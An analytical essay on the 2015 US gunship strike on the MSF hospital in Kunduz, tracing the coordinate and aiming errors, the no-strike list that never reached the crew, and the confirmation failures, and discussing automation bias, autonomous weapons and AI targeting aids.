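# The 2015 Kunduz hospital airstrike as a human–machine targeting failure

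## What happened at Kunduz, and why did the aircraft arrive without the no-strike list?

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a United States Air Force gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz. The gunship fired 211 rounds over about half an hour and killed 42 people, by MSF's later count. Its crew meant to hit another building some 400 metres away, where Afghan troops expected to find Taliban fighters, and a controller on the ground had given the crew the correct coordinates for it. People made every decision that led to the strike, but they relied on cameras, a fire control computer, radios and a satellite link, some of which were working badly or had stopped working.

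American investigators put the toll at at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF arrived at a higher figure of 42 dead in December 2015, after its staff had searched the rubble, interviewed the families of missing people and checked with other hospitals. The dead were 14 staff members, 24 patients and four relatives of patients. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the US government took its casualty estimates mainly from MSF and had not independently verified them, so the figure of 30 is better read as an early stage of MSF's count than as a competing estimate.

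How long the attack lasted is harder to settle. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), a news report on the investigation, gives the military's figure as 30 minutes and nine seconds. MSF maintains that the assault went on for more than an hour (Red River Radio, 2016). The military's figure is probably the better one for the gunfire itself, because its investigators had cockpit recordings.

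### The battle for the city

Taliban fighters attacked Kunduz on the evening of 27 September 2015. By the next evening Afghan government forces had withdrawn, leaving most of the city to the Taliban. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described what followed in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015). US Special Forces and their Afghan counterparts reached a camp beside the airfield early on 29 September and had to defend the airfield that evening. On 30 September they moved into the city and set up in the provincial police chief's compound, where they stayed longer than they had intended. By the early hours of 3 October they had been fighting for nearly five days and nights.

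The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides about the strike, describes these soldiers as exhausted, outnumbered and short of ammunition and batteries. They had only just met their Afghan partners, who had lost the city days earlier, and had to persuade them to fight for it again. Meetings with Afghan and allied leaders had left the soldiers believing that failure was not an option.

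The hospital kept working through all this. It had treated more than 22,000 people in 2014, and on the night of the strike it had 105 patients. MSF banned weapons on the premises and treated the wounded of both sides. It estimated that about 20 of the 105 patients were Taliban and three or four were government fighters. The journalist May Jeong reported in *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (The Intercept, 2016) that on the morning before the strike, the nurse Mohammad Poya found the refrigerators in the hospital's morgue full.

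On the evening of 2 October, the Afghan special forces told the American ground force commander in the police compound that they would carry out a clearing operation that night. One of their objectives was a facility they believed insurgents had occupied, a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service. The Afghan forces asked for air support, and the ground force commander agreed to have it on standby. He stayed in the police compound, where he could not see the NDS facility or the hospital.

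### The aircraft and the people directing it

The aircraft on standby was an AC-130U, a large four-engined transport plane that the Air Force had converted into a gunship. Its weapons (a 105mm gun, a 40mm cannon and a smaller rotary gun) point out of one side, and the pilot flies in a circle to keep them aimed at the same spot. The crew aim with cameras and a fire control computer. When someone enters coordinates, the computer turns the sensors towards that place. The TV sensor operator, who steers the camera, then finds the target by eye and keeps watching it. A fire control officer manages the targeting computer and the weapons, and the aircraft commander decides whether to fire.

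A gunship crew supporting troops in a city depends heavily on the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a soldier on the ground who radios the ground force commander's requests to the aircraft. At Kunduz, the controller was with the ground force commander and could not see the target either.

Two safeguards applied between a request for a strike and the crew's decision to fire. The first came from the rules of engagement, the military orders that say when and against whom soldiers may use force. They called for positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is lawful, which a crew establishes by watching the target and questioning the controller. The second was the no-strike list, a US military database of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. The list does not depend on what anyone can see from the air, but it works only if somebody checks a proposed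 target's location against it.

### Where the hospital's coordinates went

The hospital had been on the no-strike list, with its correct location, since October 2014. On 29 September 2015, with fighting all around the hospital, MSF sent the coordinates again to several recipients in the American and NATO chains of command. Campbell's headquarters received them and passed them to subordinate headquarters. According to the Army's investigation report, at least 35 people received them. Two days before the strike, Carter Malkasian, an adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington, emailed MSF to ask whether Taliban fighters were "holed up" in the building. According to The Washington Times (2016), an officer in an operations centre told investigators about seeing a sheet of paper with the hospital's grid coordinates when coming on shift at least two days before the strike.

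But according to the Department of Defense's slides, the soldiers in the police compound did not know that MSF had a facility in Kunduz.

The aircraft seems to have arrived without the no-strike list because of how operations were approved. A unit planning an operation submits a concept of operations for approval, a document describing what it intends to do and with what support. The investigators found that this process did not require anyone to consult the list. Nobody added the protected sites to the Kunduz plan on their own initiative, and The Washington Times quoted the investigators as calling the list "available but not considered". Campbell also said there was no single system for vetting proposed targets against the list. So many people received MSF's warning, but acting on it was nobody's task. Even the military did not find it easy to say whose task it should have been, and included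 the question in the training slides as a discussion point for students.

### How the list missed the aircraft

The crew could also have received the no-strike list while preparing for takeoff, but the aircraft launched 69 minutes early in response to a report of "troops in contact", the military's term for friendly forces under fire. Such a report requires an immediate response, so the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need the aircraft, and commanders diverted it in flight to support the ground force commander in Kunduz.

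The crew had taken off with a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. The Department of Defense said this was not unusual, because crews expected to receive the rest of their information electronically on the way. The Washington Times reported that the aircraft's computers also held the concept of operations, but that document did not contain the no-strike list.

According to the investigation report's timeline, headquarters emailed the no-strike list of protected sites to the crew at 18:47, and the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. The failure, which happened during refuelling, cut off email, text chat and the ability to send video to headquarters.

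The broken link can hardly account for everything, because it failed more than two hours after the email was sent. Nobody checked that the crew had received the message. Voice radio still worked after the link went down, but neither headquarters nor the crew used it to pass on the protected sites. According to the Department of Defense's slides, the crew could have asked for more information en route. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike* recounts that the gunship circled for more than an hour before it fired, so there was still time to get the list. The rush explains how the aircraft left without the list, but not why it still lacked the list at two in the morning.

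Campbell reported that the investigators counted the loss of the aircraft's electronic communications among the failures that contributed to the strike without causing it. The habit of launching with very little information had been tolerable because the data link could supply the rest. The same link carried the mission documents, the written messages and the video that would have let headquarters see what the crew saw, so a single fault removed them all at once. The crew could have received the most important items by voice radio, but only if someone had noticed what was missing and read it out, and a crew that has never seen a list of protected sites has little to remind it that the list is missing.

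The military's later fix is consistent with this diagnosis. Aircraft now take off with the no-strike database already loaded, "to minimize the reliance on post-launch communications", according to *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the U.S. Central Command press release that accompanied the report.

A copy of the no-strike list on the aircraft would have given the crew one more good chance to catch the error, but it might not have saved the hospital. Campbell correctly said that the missing materials would have identified the hospital's location. However, someone on board would still have had to compare the list with the position of the building in the camera's view, which the crew took for the NDS facility. The headquarters at Bagram Airfield had access to the list all night, but when the crew radioed the coordinates of their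 target a minute before firing, the staff there did not recognise them as the hospital's.

### Flags on the roof

MSF had laid its own flags on the hospital's roof. According to U.S. Central Command's summary, the investigators found that the building had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that was "readily visible to the aircrew at night". These statements can both be true, because an MSF flag identifies the organisation but is not one of the emblems that soldiers of every country learn to recognise as the sign of a medical site. In its slides, the Department of Defense went further and said that the hospital had no traditionally accepted markings.

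Even a large painted cross might not have stood out to the crew, who were looking through sensors in the dark, because an infrared camera registers heat. More importantly, the no-strike list exists so that a hospital's safety doesn't depend on what a crew can see from the air. MSF had supplied the hospital's coordinates, which identify it equally well by day and by night.

### What the evidence consists of

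Most of what outsiders know about the American side of that night comes from the investigation report. Major General William Hickman led the inquiry with two other generals, all three from outside Afghanistan. Campbell, who had ordered it, approved the result on 21 November 2015. The team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff and aircrew, and gathered more than 3,000 pages of documents. They also had cockpit recordings of the crew. The recordings are stronger evidence than the interviews because they show who said what and when. Interviews with people who may face punishment are less reliable, especially about what those people believed at the time. This weakness matters because the military's central conclusion is that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital.

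U.S. Central Command published the report on 29 April 2016 with many passages blacked out. The command said the redactions protected classified information and the privacy of service members, some of whom still belonged to sensitive units. *Killing over Kunduz*, a long post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, objects that some deletions seem to serve only to avoid embarrassment. Deleting the name of the data link that failed protected very little, because the Department of Defense's own slides identify it as the Ku-band Satellite System.

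The other official inquiries are no help. *An environment conducive to mistakes* (2019), an article on the legal lessons of the attack, lists four investigations: American, Afghan, NATO and MSF's own. Neither the Afghan government nor NATO published its findings, although Campbell had announced in November 2015 that NATO's report would come out within days. The American report later disappeared from the official website, though copies survive elsewhere. MSF did publish its review, which is a good source for events inside the hospital but not for those in the cockpit.

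None of these bodies was independent of the events, which concerned MSF because the American account had changed repeatedly in the first days. American officials first described possible collateral damage near a hospital, then said Afghan forces under fire had requested the strike, and then said the decision was made within the American chain of command. Some Afghan officials defended the strike by claiming that Taliban fighters had been hiding in the hospital, which MSF denied. MSF turned to the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can establish facts but does not issue verdicts.

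Journalists filled some of the gaps by interviewing survivors and Afghan soldiers. But a former Afghan special forces commander told Jeong, in a passage that Geographical Imaginations reproduces, that even the people who were there could not say what they had seen. When the American report came out, Doctors Without Borders still wanted to know how the Afghan forces had described their target, which soldiers, if any, could see the NDS facility during the attack, and how many times Afghan troops had warned the Americans that the gunship was firing at the wrong place.

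## How did correct coordinates lead to fire on the wrong building?

When the gunship was far away, the correct coordinates pointed its camera at an empty field, so the crew stopped relying on them and picked out the wrong building by eye. The same coordinates later brought the camera to the right building, but the crew went back to the one they had picked. The cockpit transcript in the Army's investigation report records these steps in order, though parts of it are redacted.

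### A camera pointing at a field

As the aircraft approached Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them. Intelligence reports had warned that insurgents had such missiles, and the military judged that this one came from a shoulder-fired launcher, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's slides. The pilot moved away to an orbit that Campbell put at about eight miles from the mission area, several miles wider than normal.

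The crew entered the controller's correct coordinates while the aircraft was far from the target, and the camera turned to an open field 329 metres from the NDS facility. The fire control computer calculates where to point the camera from the aircraft's position, tilt and heading, and the target's position. The farther the aircraft is from the target, the more a small error in the calculated direction shifts the point where the camera is aimed.

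The angular error could have been only about 1.5 degrees, which corresponds to a sideways miss of 329 metres at eight miles (about 13 kilometres). This calculation is an illustration, not one of the investigators' findings. At 3 kilometres, an assumed distance for a closer orbit, the same angle would have produced a miss of about 75 metres, and the camera would have been pointed at the NDS facility or its immediate surroundings.

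That calculation treats the error as purely sideways. A camera that points slightly too high or too low misses by even more at long range, because it looks across the city at a shallow angle and a tiny tilt moves its aim a long way over the ground. For an aircraft at a constant height, this miss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so 329 metres at 13 kilometres would shrink to less than 20 metres at 3 kilometres. The real error may have been a mixture of the two. The Department of Defense's slides attribute it to both the aircraft's distance and its angle to the target.

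The crew saw an open field, which nobody could mistake for a Taliban command post, so they knew at once that something was wrong. Either the coordinates were bad or the camera was badly aimed, and the crew don't seem to have worked out which before they started looking for a building.

### The hospital goes into the computer

The crew asked for a physical description of the target. Afghan forces provided one, and the controller relayed it to the aircraft, according to U.S. Central Command findings quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016). The crew then searched around the field for something that matched it. *Multiple Failures Led To Afghan Hospital Attack* (2015), an article in the trade publication AINonline, reports that they settled on the nearest large building, which was the hospital.

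The crew then entered the hospital's position in the fire control system. Crews routinely do this with a target so that they can return the camera to the same spot without searching again. They could now find the hospital as reliably as if the controller had given them its coordinates, and nothing in the stored position showed that it was a guess made by eye from eight miles away.

The crew now had two positions for one target. The controller's was right, and theirs was off by far more than the size of any building. Comparing the two would have shown that the building on the screen was not where the ground force had asked them to strike. The crew still would not have known which position to believe, but they could have asked the controller about the mismatch, a much more precise question than whether the building looked right.

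### The second, correct reading

The fault cleared after the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, and the controller's coordinates now pointed the camera at the NDS facility. The TV sensor operator said the facility looked like a prison and asked to be certain which compound was the target. According to Texas Public Radio, the operator also suggested that this second building was the correct target.

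The navigator answered "Copy", which on the radio means only that the listener has heard the message. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to a field, which had been true from eight miles away but no longer was. So the controller learned of a problem with the coordinates, but not that they now led to a building or that a crew member thought it might be the right one.

This was probably the best chance anyone had to prevent the attack. The same coordinates had led to two different places, so the coordinates could hardly be at fault. The aircraft's position had changed, and the reading from close in deserved more trust than the one from far out. The crew could have worked this out without a satellite link or a no-strike list. According to AINonline, aircraft of this type carry two or three sensor turrets, so the crew may have been able to watch both buildings at once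 and describe the differences to the controller.

Campbell said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description of the facility" and did not rely on the coordinates at that point. According to U.S. Central Command, the crew redirected the weapons to the building they had looked at first after exchanges with the ground force commander and the controller.

The mistake is understandable. The crew believed the coordinates had already been wrong once, and they had since found a building that matched the Afghans' description. By the time they found the NDS facility, they had already accepted that building as the target. But the TV sensor operator had been through the same events and still noticed the problem, so the crew was capable of noticing it.

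### Confirmation from people who could not see

After this, the crew asked the ground team for confirmation. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* describes them as hardly able to believe that this was the right building and asking again and again. According to the Department of Defense's slides, the only reply to their attempts to verify the target was "affirmative".

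The crew were the only people in the conversation who could see the building, but they did not know that the controller had no view of it. They described what was on their screen, and the controller and the ground force commander compared that with what Afghan soldiers had told them and agreed that it matched. The features they discussed were a wall, an arched gate and a T-shaped building. To the crew, the reply must have sounded like confirmation from someone looking at the same place.

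A matching description is good evidence that a building is the target if few other buildings would match it. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its slides that this description lacked distinction and could have fitted numerous structures in Kunduz. If the controller would have said yes to almost any large compound with a wall and a gate, a yes was about as likely for the wrong building as for the right one, and it should have left the crew no more certain than before. Asking again could not help, because each answer drew on the same second-hand description.

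The crew might have broken this circular exchange by asking the controller whether he could see the building, asking him for a feature they had not already mentioned, or describing the NDS facility and asking whether that sounded more like the target. The controller could also have told them, without being asked, that he could not see it.

A video feed from the aircraft might also have helped. The controller carried a ROVER, a portable receiver that displays video from an aircraft's camera, but it was not working. Even a working ROVER might have stayed blank, because the aircraft could no longer transmit video. The controller had not seen the NDS facility that night, so the video would have been most useful to an Afghan soldier who knew what the facility looked like.

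Meanwhile the crew watched the hospital for over an hour and saw several people walking about, none of whom appeared to be armed. This should have counted against the building being a Taliban command post, though not decisively, since fighters can stay indoors and hide their weapons. When the crew asked what the ground force intended for the people in the compound, they were told to strike the T-shaped building and any "squirters", military slang for people running away from a target. The slides define the word as enemy personnel, but at the hospital it came to mean anyone who tried to escape the fire.

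### The convoy that was not under attack

The request to fire also rested on a mistake about where the Afghan troops were. The ground force commander believed that an Afghan convoy was under fire near the target, but according to the investigation report, the convoy was about nine kilometres away and nobody was threatening it.

His own surroundings may have encouraged the error. The police compound was taking sporadic heavy fire from every direction, and a listener in a city can't tell from the sound of shooting who is firing at whom. *The night the hospital in Kunduz became a U.S. military target* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that a security guard who lived near the hospital said there was no fighting at all that night and the city was calm. He knew only what he could hear from his room, and his memory of a calm city conflicts with the American account of the police compound. But his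 account of the hospital's neighbourhood agrees with the investigators' finding that the crew observed no hostile activity there.

The convoy made the strike seem urgent. If Afghan soldiers had been dying a few hundred metres from the building on the screen, another ten minutes of questions could have cost lives. With no soldiers in danger there, the gunship could have kept circling until somebody had resolved the discrepancy between the two positions. The false belief also reached the headquarters at Bagram, where, Campbell said, staff thought the ground force needed air support for its immediate protection. He counted this among the reasons they missed the next warning.

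### One minute before firing

At about 2:07 the crew radioed the headquarters at Bagram that they were about to engage and gave their target's coordinates, which were the hospital's. Someone there acknowledged the call, but nobody read the coordinates back or plotted them on a map.

Reading the coordinates back over the radio would not have been enough, because a readback catches transmission errors and there had been none. The crew would have confirmed that these were the coordinates they meant. Somebody had to compare them with another source, and either the no-strike list or the coordinates of the NDS facility would have worked. Military grid references give distances east and north, so a gap of 400 metres is easy to see in the digits.

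The message gave the staff a late and weak chance to catch the mistake. They had a minute, no video, and no particular reason to think that a strike that had been confirmed several times was aimed at a hospital. But this was the only point before the attack when people outside the aircraft could have checked the crew's target, because the message contained the building's position and all the earlier talk had been about what a building looked like.

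### Half an hour of fire

The gunship opened fire at 2:08. It hit the T-shaped building first and then groups of people running from it. The ground force sent the crew no reports during the attack. According to the Department of Defense's slides, the Americans in the police compound were waiting for a damage assessment and assumed that the aircraft was striking the NDS facility.

MSF's first warnings reached the Americans at about 2:19, and the firing continued until about 2:37. About 18 minutes of the 29-minute attack therefore came after MSF had told the military what was happening. The official accounts differ slightly on the times and more seriously on what ended the firing.

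| Account | First warning | How the firing ended |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, November 2015 | 2:20, a call to a special operations officer at Bagram | Headquarters and the commander grasped the error at 2:37, when the aircraft had already stopped |
| U.S. Central Command, April 2016 | From about 2:19, to several US officials | The ground force commander halted the strike at about 2:38 |
| U.S. Department of Defense, training slides | 12 minutes after the crew reported that they were about to fire | The controller radioed the aircraft and called for a ceasefire |

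The minute's difference in the times is unimportant, but if Campbell's version is right, the gunship had already finished firing when the order to stop came, and MSF's calls did not shorten the attack. In the other two accounts, the warning did eventually reach the crew. All three accounts come from the same investigation, and the cockpit recordings should settle the point, so it is odd that the military published both versions.

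U.S. Central Command attributed the delay in stopping the strike to initial uncertainty about who was firing on the hospital and the need to pass the message through several levels of command. According to the Department of Defense's slides, such reports also need verifying, which took about 20 minutes. Verification is sensible in general, because false reports are common in battle, but it was a poor fit for this case. About twelve minutes earlier, the headquarters had acknowledged a gunship's call that it was about to fire in Kunduz and had received the coordinates. A provisional order to pause would have done little harm if MSF had been wrong, because the aircraft could have resumed firing at any time. Instead, the staff looked for confirmation before stopping a strike that they had let begin without checking its position. The investigators found that several people took inadequate steps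 during this period.

MSF kept trying other routes. According to TRANSCEND's *The View from the Doctors Without Borders Hospital*, MSF's New York office called a contact at the Department of Defense at 2:32, while its representative in Kabul called a liaison officer, who replied at 2:45 that word had gone out on "several channels". At 2:50 MSF contacted the Afghan Interior Ministry. By the military's account, the strike had ended before the last two exchanges. They fit MSF's belief that the attack lasted more than an hour, but it is also possible that people in distant offices did not yet know it was over.

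### Did Afghan forces want the hospital hit?

A rival explanation is that the Americans' confusion was not wholly accidental. In *Doctors With Enemies* (The New York Times Magazine, 2016), the journalist Matthieu Aikins asked whether Afghan forces had steered the gunship towards the hospital because they mistrusted MSF for treating wounded Taliban fighters. In the PBS interview *Did Afghan troops manipulate the U.S. into bombing Doctors Without Borders hospital*, he said there was evidence, some of it in the military's own redacted report, that Afghan forces may have given a description that matched the hospital exactly. According to The World's *Probe reveals new details about US attack MSF hospital Afghanistan* (2016), he also argued that accounts of the attack had played down the Afghan army's role.

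May Jeong (2017) examined the same suspicion and reported that MSF had that week sent the coordinates to Afghanistan's National Security Council and to its ministries of defence, the interior, foreign affairs and public health. Ignorance of the hospital's location would therefore be a weak defence for the Afghan government as a whole. It is less certain that anyone passed the coordinates on to the soldiers in Kunduz, given that the American chain of command had failed to do so.

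The main problem with the theory that Afghan forces plotted to have the hospital hit is that the coordinates they supplied were correct. Anyone who wanted an American aircraft to destroy the hospital could have given its position and called it a Taliban headquarters. The coordinates they gave would have led a gunship in its normal orbit to the NDS facility, as they did once this gunship returned to that orbit. With those coordinates, hitting the hospital required a missile scare, a wide orbit and a camera error that happened to fall near the hospital, and plotters could not have arranged any of these.

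A narrower version of the theory survives this objection. When the coordinates appeared to have failed and the crew asked for a description, an Afghan soldier could have described the hospital instead of the NDS facility, even if he hadn't supplied the coordinates and knew nothing about the camera. But the public record offers little support for this. Campbell said only that the description "roughly matched" the hospital, and walls and gates are common. The crew and the controller had also been trading descriptions for some time by the end, so even a close match could partly reflect what the crew had said they saw.

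Afghan officials later claimed that Taliban fighters were in the hospital, but this is weak evidence that any of them had wanted it destroyed. They might also have said so to defend an ally's blunder, or because they believed the rumour.

An accident is therefore the better explanation on the present evidence. It accounts for the correct coordinates and relies mostly on errors recorded in the cockpit transcript. Even if an Afghan soldier did describe the hospital on purpose, the crew still had to set aside the second reading and the headquarters had to miss the coordinates. The original Afghan description could change this assessment, if it were available in the speaker's own language and from before the crew had said what they were looking at. An inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission might have asked the soldiers, but neither the American nor the Afghan government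 had consented to one when MSF (2015) published its internal review that November.

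## Was it automation bias, and would more automation have prevented it?

Kunduz is a poor example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. When the gunship's computer pointed the camera at the right building, the crew went back to one they had picked by eye. The case is also weak evidence that machines would remove human error, because the computer had been wrong first.

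*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on information from a machine, even when other sources contradict it or would if someone checked them. It distinguishes this from complacency, in which people assume that a system is working and fail to check. Under this definition, an operator who follows a faulty instrument is not showing automation bias if they had no way to discover the fault.

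Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, whether or not that belief came from a machine. Distrusting an instrument is not a bias when there are good grounds for thinking it faulty.

### The Patriot and the gunship

Writers on automation bias often cite an incident from the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they accepted its classification and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Coco attributes this partly to poor training, and contrasts it with the conduct of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer warning of American missiles.

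Much like Petrov, the Kunduz crew at first had good reason to doubt their system's reading. The controller's coordinates led the camera to what the TV sensor operator called "the middle of this field with a bunch of small buildings", according to Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016). But the crew kept discounting the coordinates after the camera showed the NDS facility, when that reason no longer applied.

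Confirmation bias is one explanation, since the crew already believed that the hospital matched the Afghans' description. They may instead have dismissed the coordinates after one failure and stopped paying attention to them. A notice that the aim was accurate again would have helped more in the second case than in the first. Even after the coordinates had led to the NDS facility, the navigator told the controller that they led to a field, which favours the second explanation, though both could be true.

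The crew also over-trusted the computer somewhat. The TV sensor operator said that, "unless the grids are off", the hospital was "the only large complex in the area", meaning the area around the field. The crew had rejected the exact point the computer gave them but searched nearby, so its error still influenced which building they found. Searching near the best available estimate is sensible if the error is small, but the crew didn't know how large it was.

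Complacency is easier to find on the ground. Whoever emailed the no-strike list to the aircraft never checked that it had arrived, apparently assuming the system had worked. This is close to Coco's definition of complacency.

Greater scepticism of machines, the obvious lesson of the Patriot case, would have made it even easier to dismiss the second reading at Kunduz. General warnings also have limited effect. In experiments that Coco reviews, pilots over-trusted automated systems such as engine-fire detectors even after learning that the systems could fail. In the same research, people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, and worse when it erred. An operator therefore needs to know whether the aid is working properly at that moment.

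### What a degraded system should show its users

A degraded system still works but has lost some of its accuracy, data or communications. The gunship's targeting system degraded in this way when it lost accuracy on the wide orbit, and it later recovered. In its training slides, the U.S. Department of Defense mentions no warning to the crew about either change. The Washington Times reports that the TV sensor operator found the NDS facility by re-entering the correct coordinates. The recovery seems to have been noticed only because the operator thought to retry a step that had failed.

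A better display would have shown how far off the aim might be. The computer already uses the aircraft's position and its distance from the target, so it could estimate how the likely error grows with distance and circle the area on the camera image where the target might lie. A circle around the field would have needed a radius of at least 329 metres to reach the NDS facility. A circle that size would have covered about 34 hectares of the city and given the crew a reason to look at every large compound inside it before choosing one.

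The circle would have shrunk as the aircraft returned to its normal orbit. The system could also have labelled the hospital's stored position as one the crew had chosen while the aim was poor, and required them to look again at the original coordinates before firing. They would then have had to compare the two buildings routinely, even if no operator insisted on it.

A computer can estimate only the errors its designers anticipated, so a camera knocked out of alignment could point far off target while the display showed a small error circle. Crews also learn to ignore warnings that appear too often, and this crew believed someone had just fired a missile at them.

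The Department of Defense instead recommended more realistic training and simpler guidance, and said people need a firm grasp of basic procedures that don't rely on technology, for when it fails. None of its lessons called for a targeting system that displays its own accuracy. Training in fallback procedures is sensible, but the Kunduz crew also needed to know when to stop using one. They fell back on such a procedure when they asked for a physical description, and it led them to the hospital.

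### Kunduz in the argument over autonomous weapons

In *Will Autonomous Weapons Say "No" to Illegal Orders?*, Knefel finds support in Kunduz for both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. If the computer was right in the end and people ignored it, Knefel writes, the case lends "some credence" to supporters of greater autonomy. But Knefel adds that American forces have often hit the "right" target and still killed large numbers of people, and that automation won't fix bad intelligence.

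The instruments recovered and gave the correct reading before the attack, not after the crew had begun firing, as Knefel reports. The crew therefore had time to act on it, which strengthens the argument for relying on the machine. Knefel also reports that two service members disputed the official account and said that American special operations forces had called in the strike because they thought the Taliban were using the hospital as a command centre. If they were right, the targeting error would be irrelevant. But the correct coordinates count against their claim, and against the theory that Afghan forces plotted to have the hospital hit.

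Supporters of autonomy have a fair point about the second reading. A machine would not have fixated on the hospital as a tired crew might, or withheld a doubt out of politeness. Sceptics can answer that the system around the crew was prone to failure. The aircraft moved after a missile scare, its new orbit made its targeting less accurate, and a broken satellite link had already removed other ways of checking the target. An autonomous weapon would have had to cope with the same conditions, and its designers would have had to foresee that they could occur together.

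A weapon able to refuse an unlawful attack would presumably also need some way to accept reassurance, since its first objection might be mistaken. In an experiment Knefel describes, a robot refused researchers' instruction to walk off a table, then complied when a person promised to catch it. At Kunduz the crew objected repeatedly, and a controller who couldn't see the building reassured them. A weapon that could refuse but accepted the same controller's word would have been no safer.

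### Control before the trigger

Many diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have sought to protect civilians by keeping a person in charge of the final decision to fire. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, argued that this is not enough. It found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In those cases, people decided to attack and were wrong about whom they were attacking.

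One of CNA's examples closely resembles Kunduz, although CNA does not mention the hospital strike. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and described them to American troops on the ground. Imagery analysts watching the same video had reported seeing children, but the troops were never told. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. As at Kunduz, hours of watching did little to protect civilians because the person making the decision relied on someone else's description.

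CNA proposed moving important judgements to an earlier, calmer stage. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan considered the risk to civilians more carefully when planning operations. They also studied normal civilian activity in an area and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions appeared no less effective. CNA concluded that human control should extend across the whole targeting process.

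Kunduz supports much of this argument. People controlled the weapons throughout, and the hospital's best protection, the no-strike list, had dropped out of the process at the planning stage. But the strike came six years after the reforms began, so they could evidently lapse under pressure. Once the earlier checks had failed, the only remaining check was the crew's judgement. The TV sensor operator nearly caught the mistake, which is a good reason to keep a person at that point, though not to rely on one.

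CNA also warned against judging a weapon by its hardware alone. Drones had good cameras and precise weapons, yet for a time in Afghanistan their rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA blamed a complicated command structure and information that did not reach the people who needed it. The Kunduz gunship had both problems with a crew on board, so removing the crew would not have fixed either.

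### Three ways the machine might have saved the hospital

The simplest addition would have been an automatic check of the gunship's aim point against the no-strike list. Such software now exists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for sites on the no-strike list and any other lists a commander chooses.

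That night the check would have needed both the list and the position of the building in the camera's view. The gunship had only the position, but the headquarters at Bagram had both once the crew radioed their target. A computer there could have compared them in seconds, but because the data link was down, somebody would first have had to type in the coordinates from the radio call. Even an alert two minutes late could have stopped most of the firing.

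The position the software checks also matters. A search within 500 metres of the NDS facility would have shown planners the hospital, about 400 metres away. But a circle that size covers nearly 80 hectares and in a city would probably include schools and mosques too, so people would soon get used to dismissing the alerts. A search within 50 metres of the crew's aim point would have covered a hundredth of that area and probably still found the hospital. A search that narrow works only if the system can accurately locate the point where the camera is aimed. It might have missed the hospital when the aircraft was eight miles away, but by the time the crew called Bagram, the coordinates they gave were the hospital's.

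Image recognition would have been less useful. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposes software that searches an aircraft's video for a red cross or red crescent and alerts the operator if it finds one. The software could run on board, so the broken link would not have mattered, but the Kunduz hospital had no readily visible emblem for it to detect.

They also suggest software that detects when a force has confused one target with another. One error they describe is almost exactly what happened at Kunduz. Someone correctly identifies a threat at one location, and the person who takes over mistakes something at a different location for it. To catch this from the video, software would have needed a picture of the NDS facility to compare it with. The crew probably had no useful picture, since they had to ask what the building looked like. Software working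 from the Afghans' description would have had the same trouble as the crew, because the hospital roughly matched that description.

There were other clues that the building was not what the crew thought. The Intercept reported that on the evening of 2 October the hospital was the only building lit up, and the TV sensor operator had noticed buses on its west side. A program trained on enough hospitals might have given these clues more weight than the crew did. It might also have missed them, and then the lack of an alert could have made the crew more confident. Coco calls it an error of omission when people fail to notice a problem because the machine has not flagged one.

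A weapon that followed the coordinates it was given would have needed the least information, and the aircraft already had the right coordinates from the controller. But the weapon would also have needed to aim accurately. If the gunship had fired automatically at those coordinates from its wide orbit, it would have hit the field and perhaps the small buildings in it. After returning to its normal orbit, it would have fired at the NDS facility. A guided bomb with its own reliable navigation could have hit the facility from either orbit.

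This is the best case that Kunduz offers for automation, since all the patients and staff in the hospital would probably have survived. The attack would still have been unauthorised. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack* reports that the investigators found the ground force commander lacked the authority to direct a strike in those circumstances. The convoy he wanted to protect was nowhere near either building. A weapon that follows coordinates cannot detect either problem, and if someone had supplied the hospital's coordinates by mistake, it would have hit the hospital without the hour of doubt that the crew went through.

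### What early AI targeting adds

The US military did not have modern image recognition at Kunduz in 2015. In 2017 it launched Project Maven, a programme for detecting people, vehicles and other objects in surveillance video, and that December the software arrived at an American base in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the software arrived, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm.

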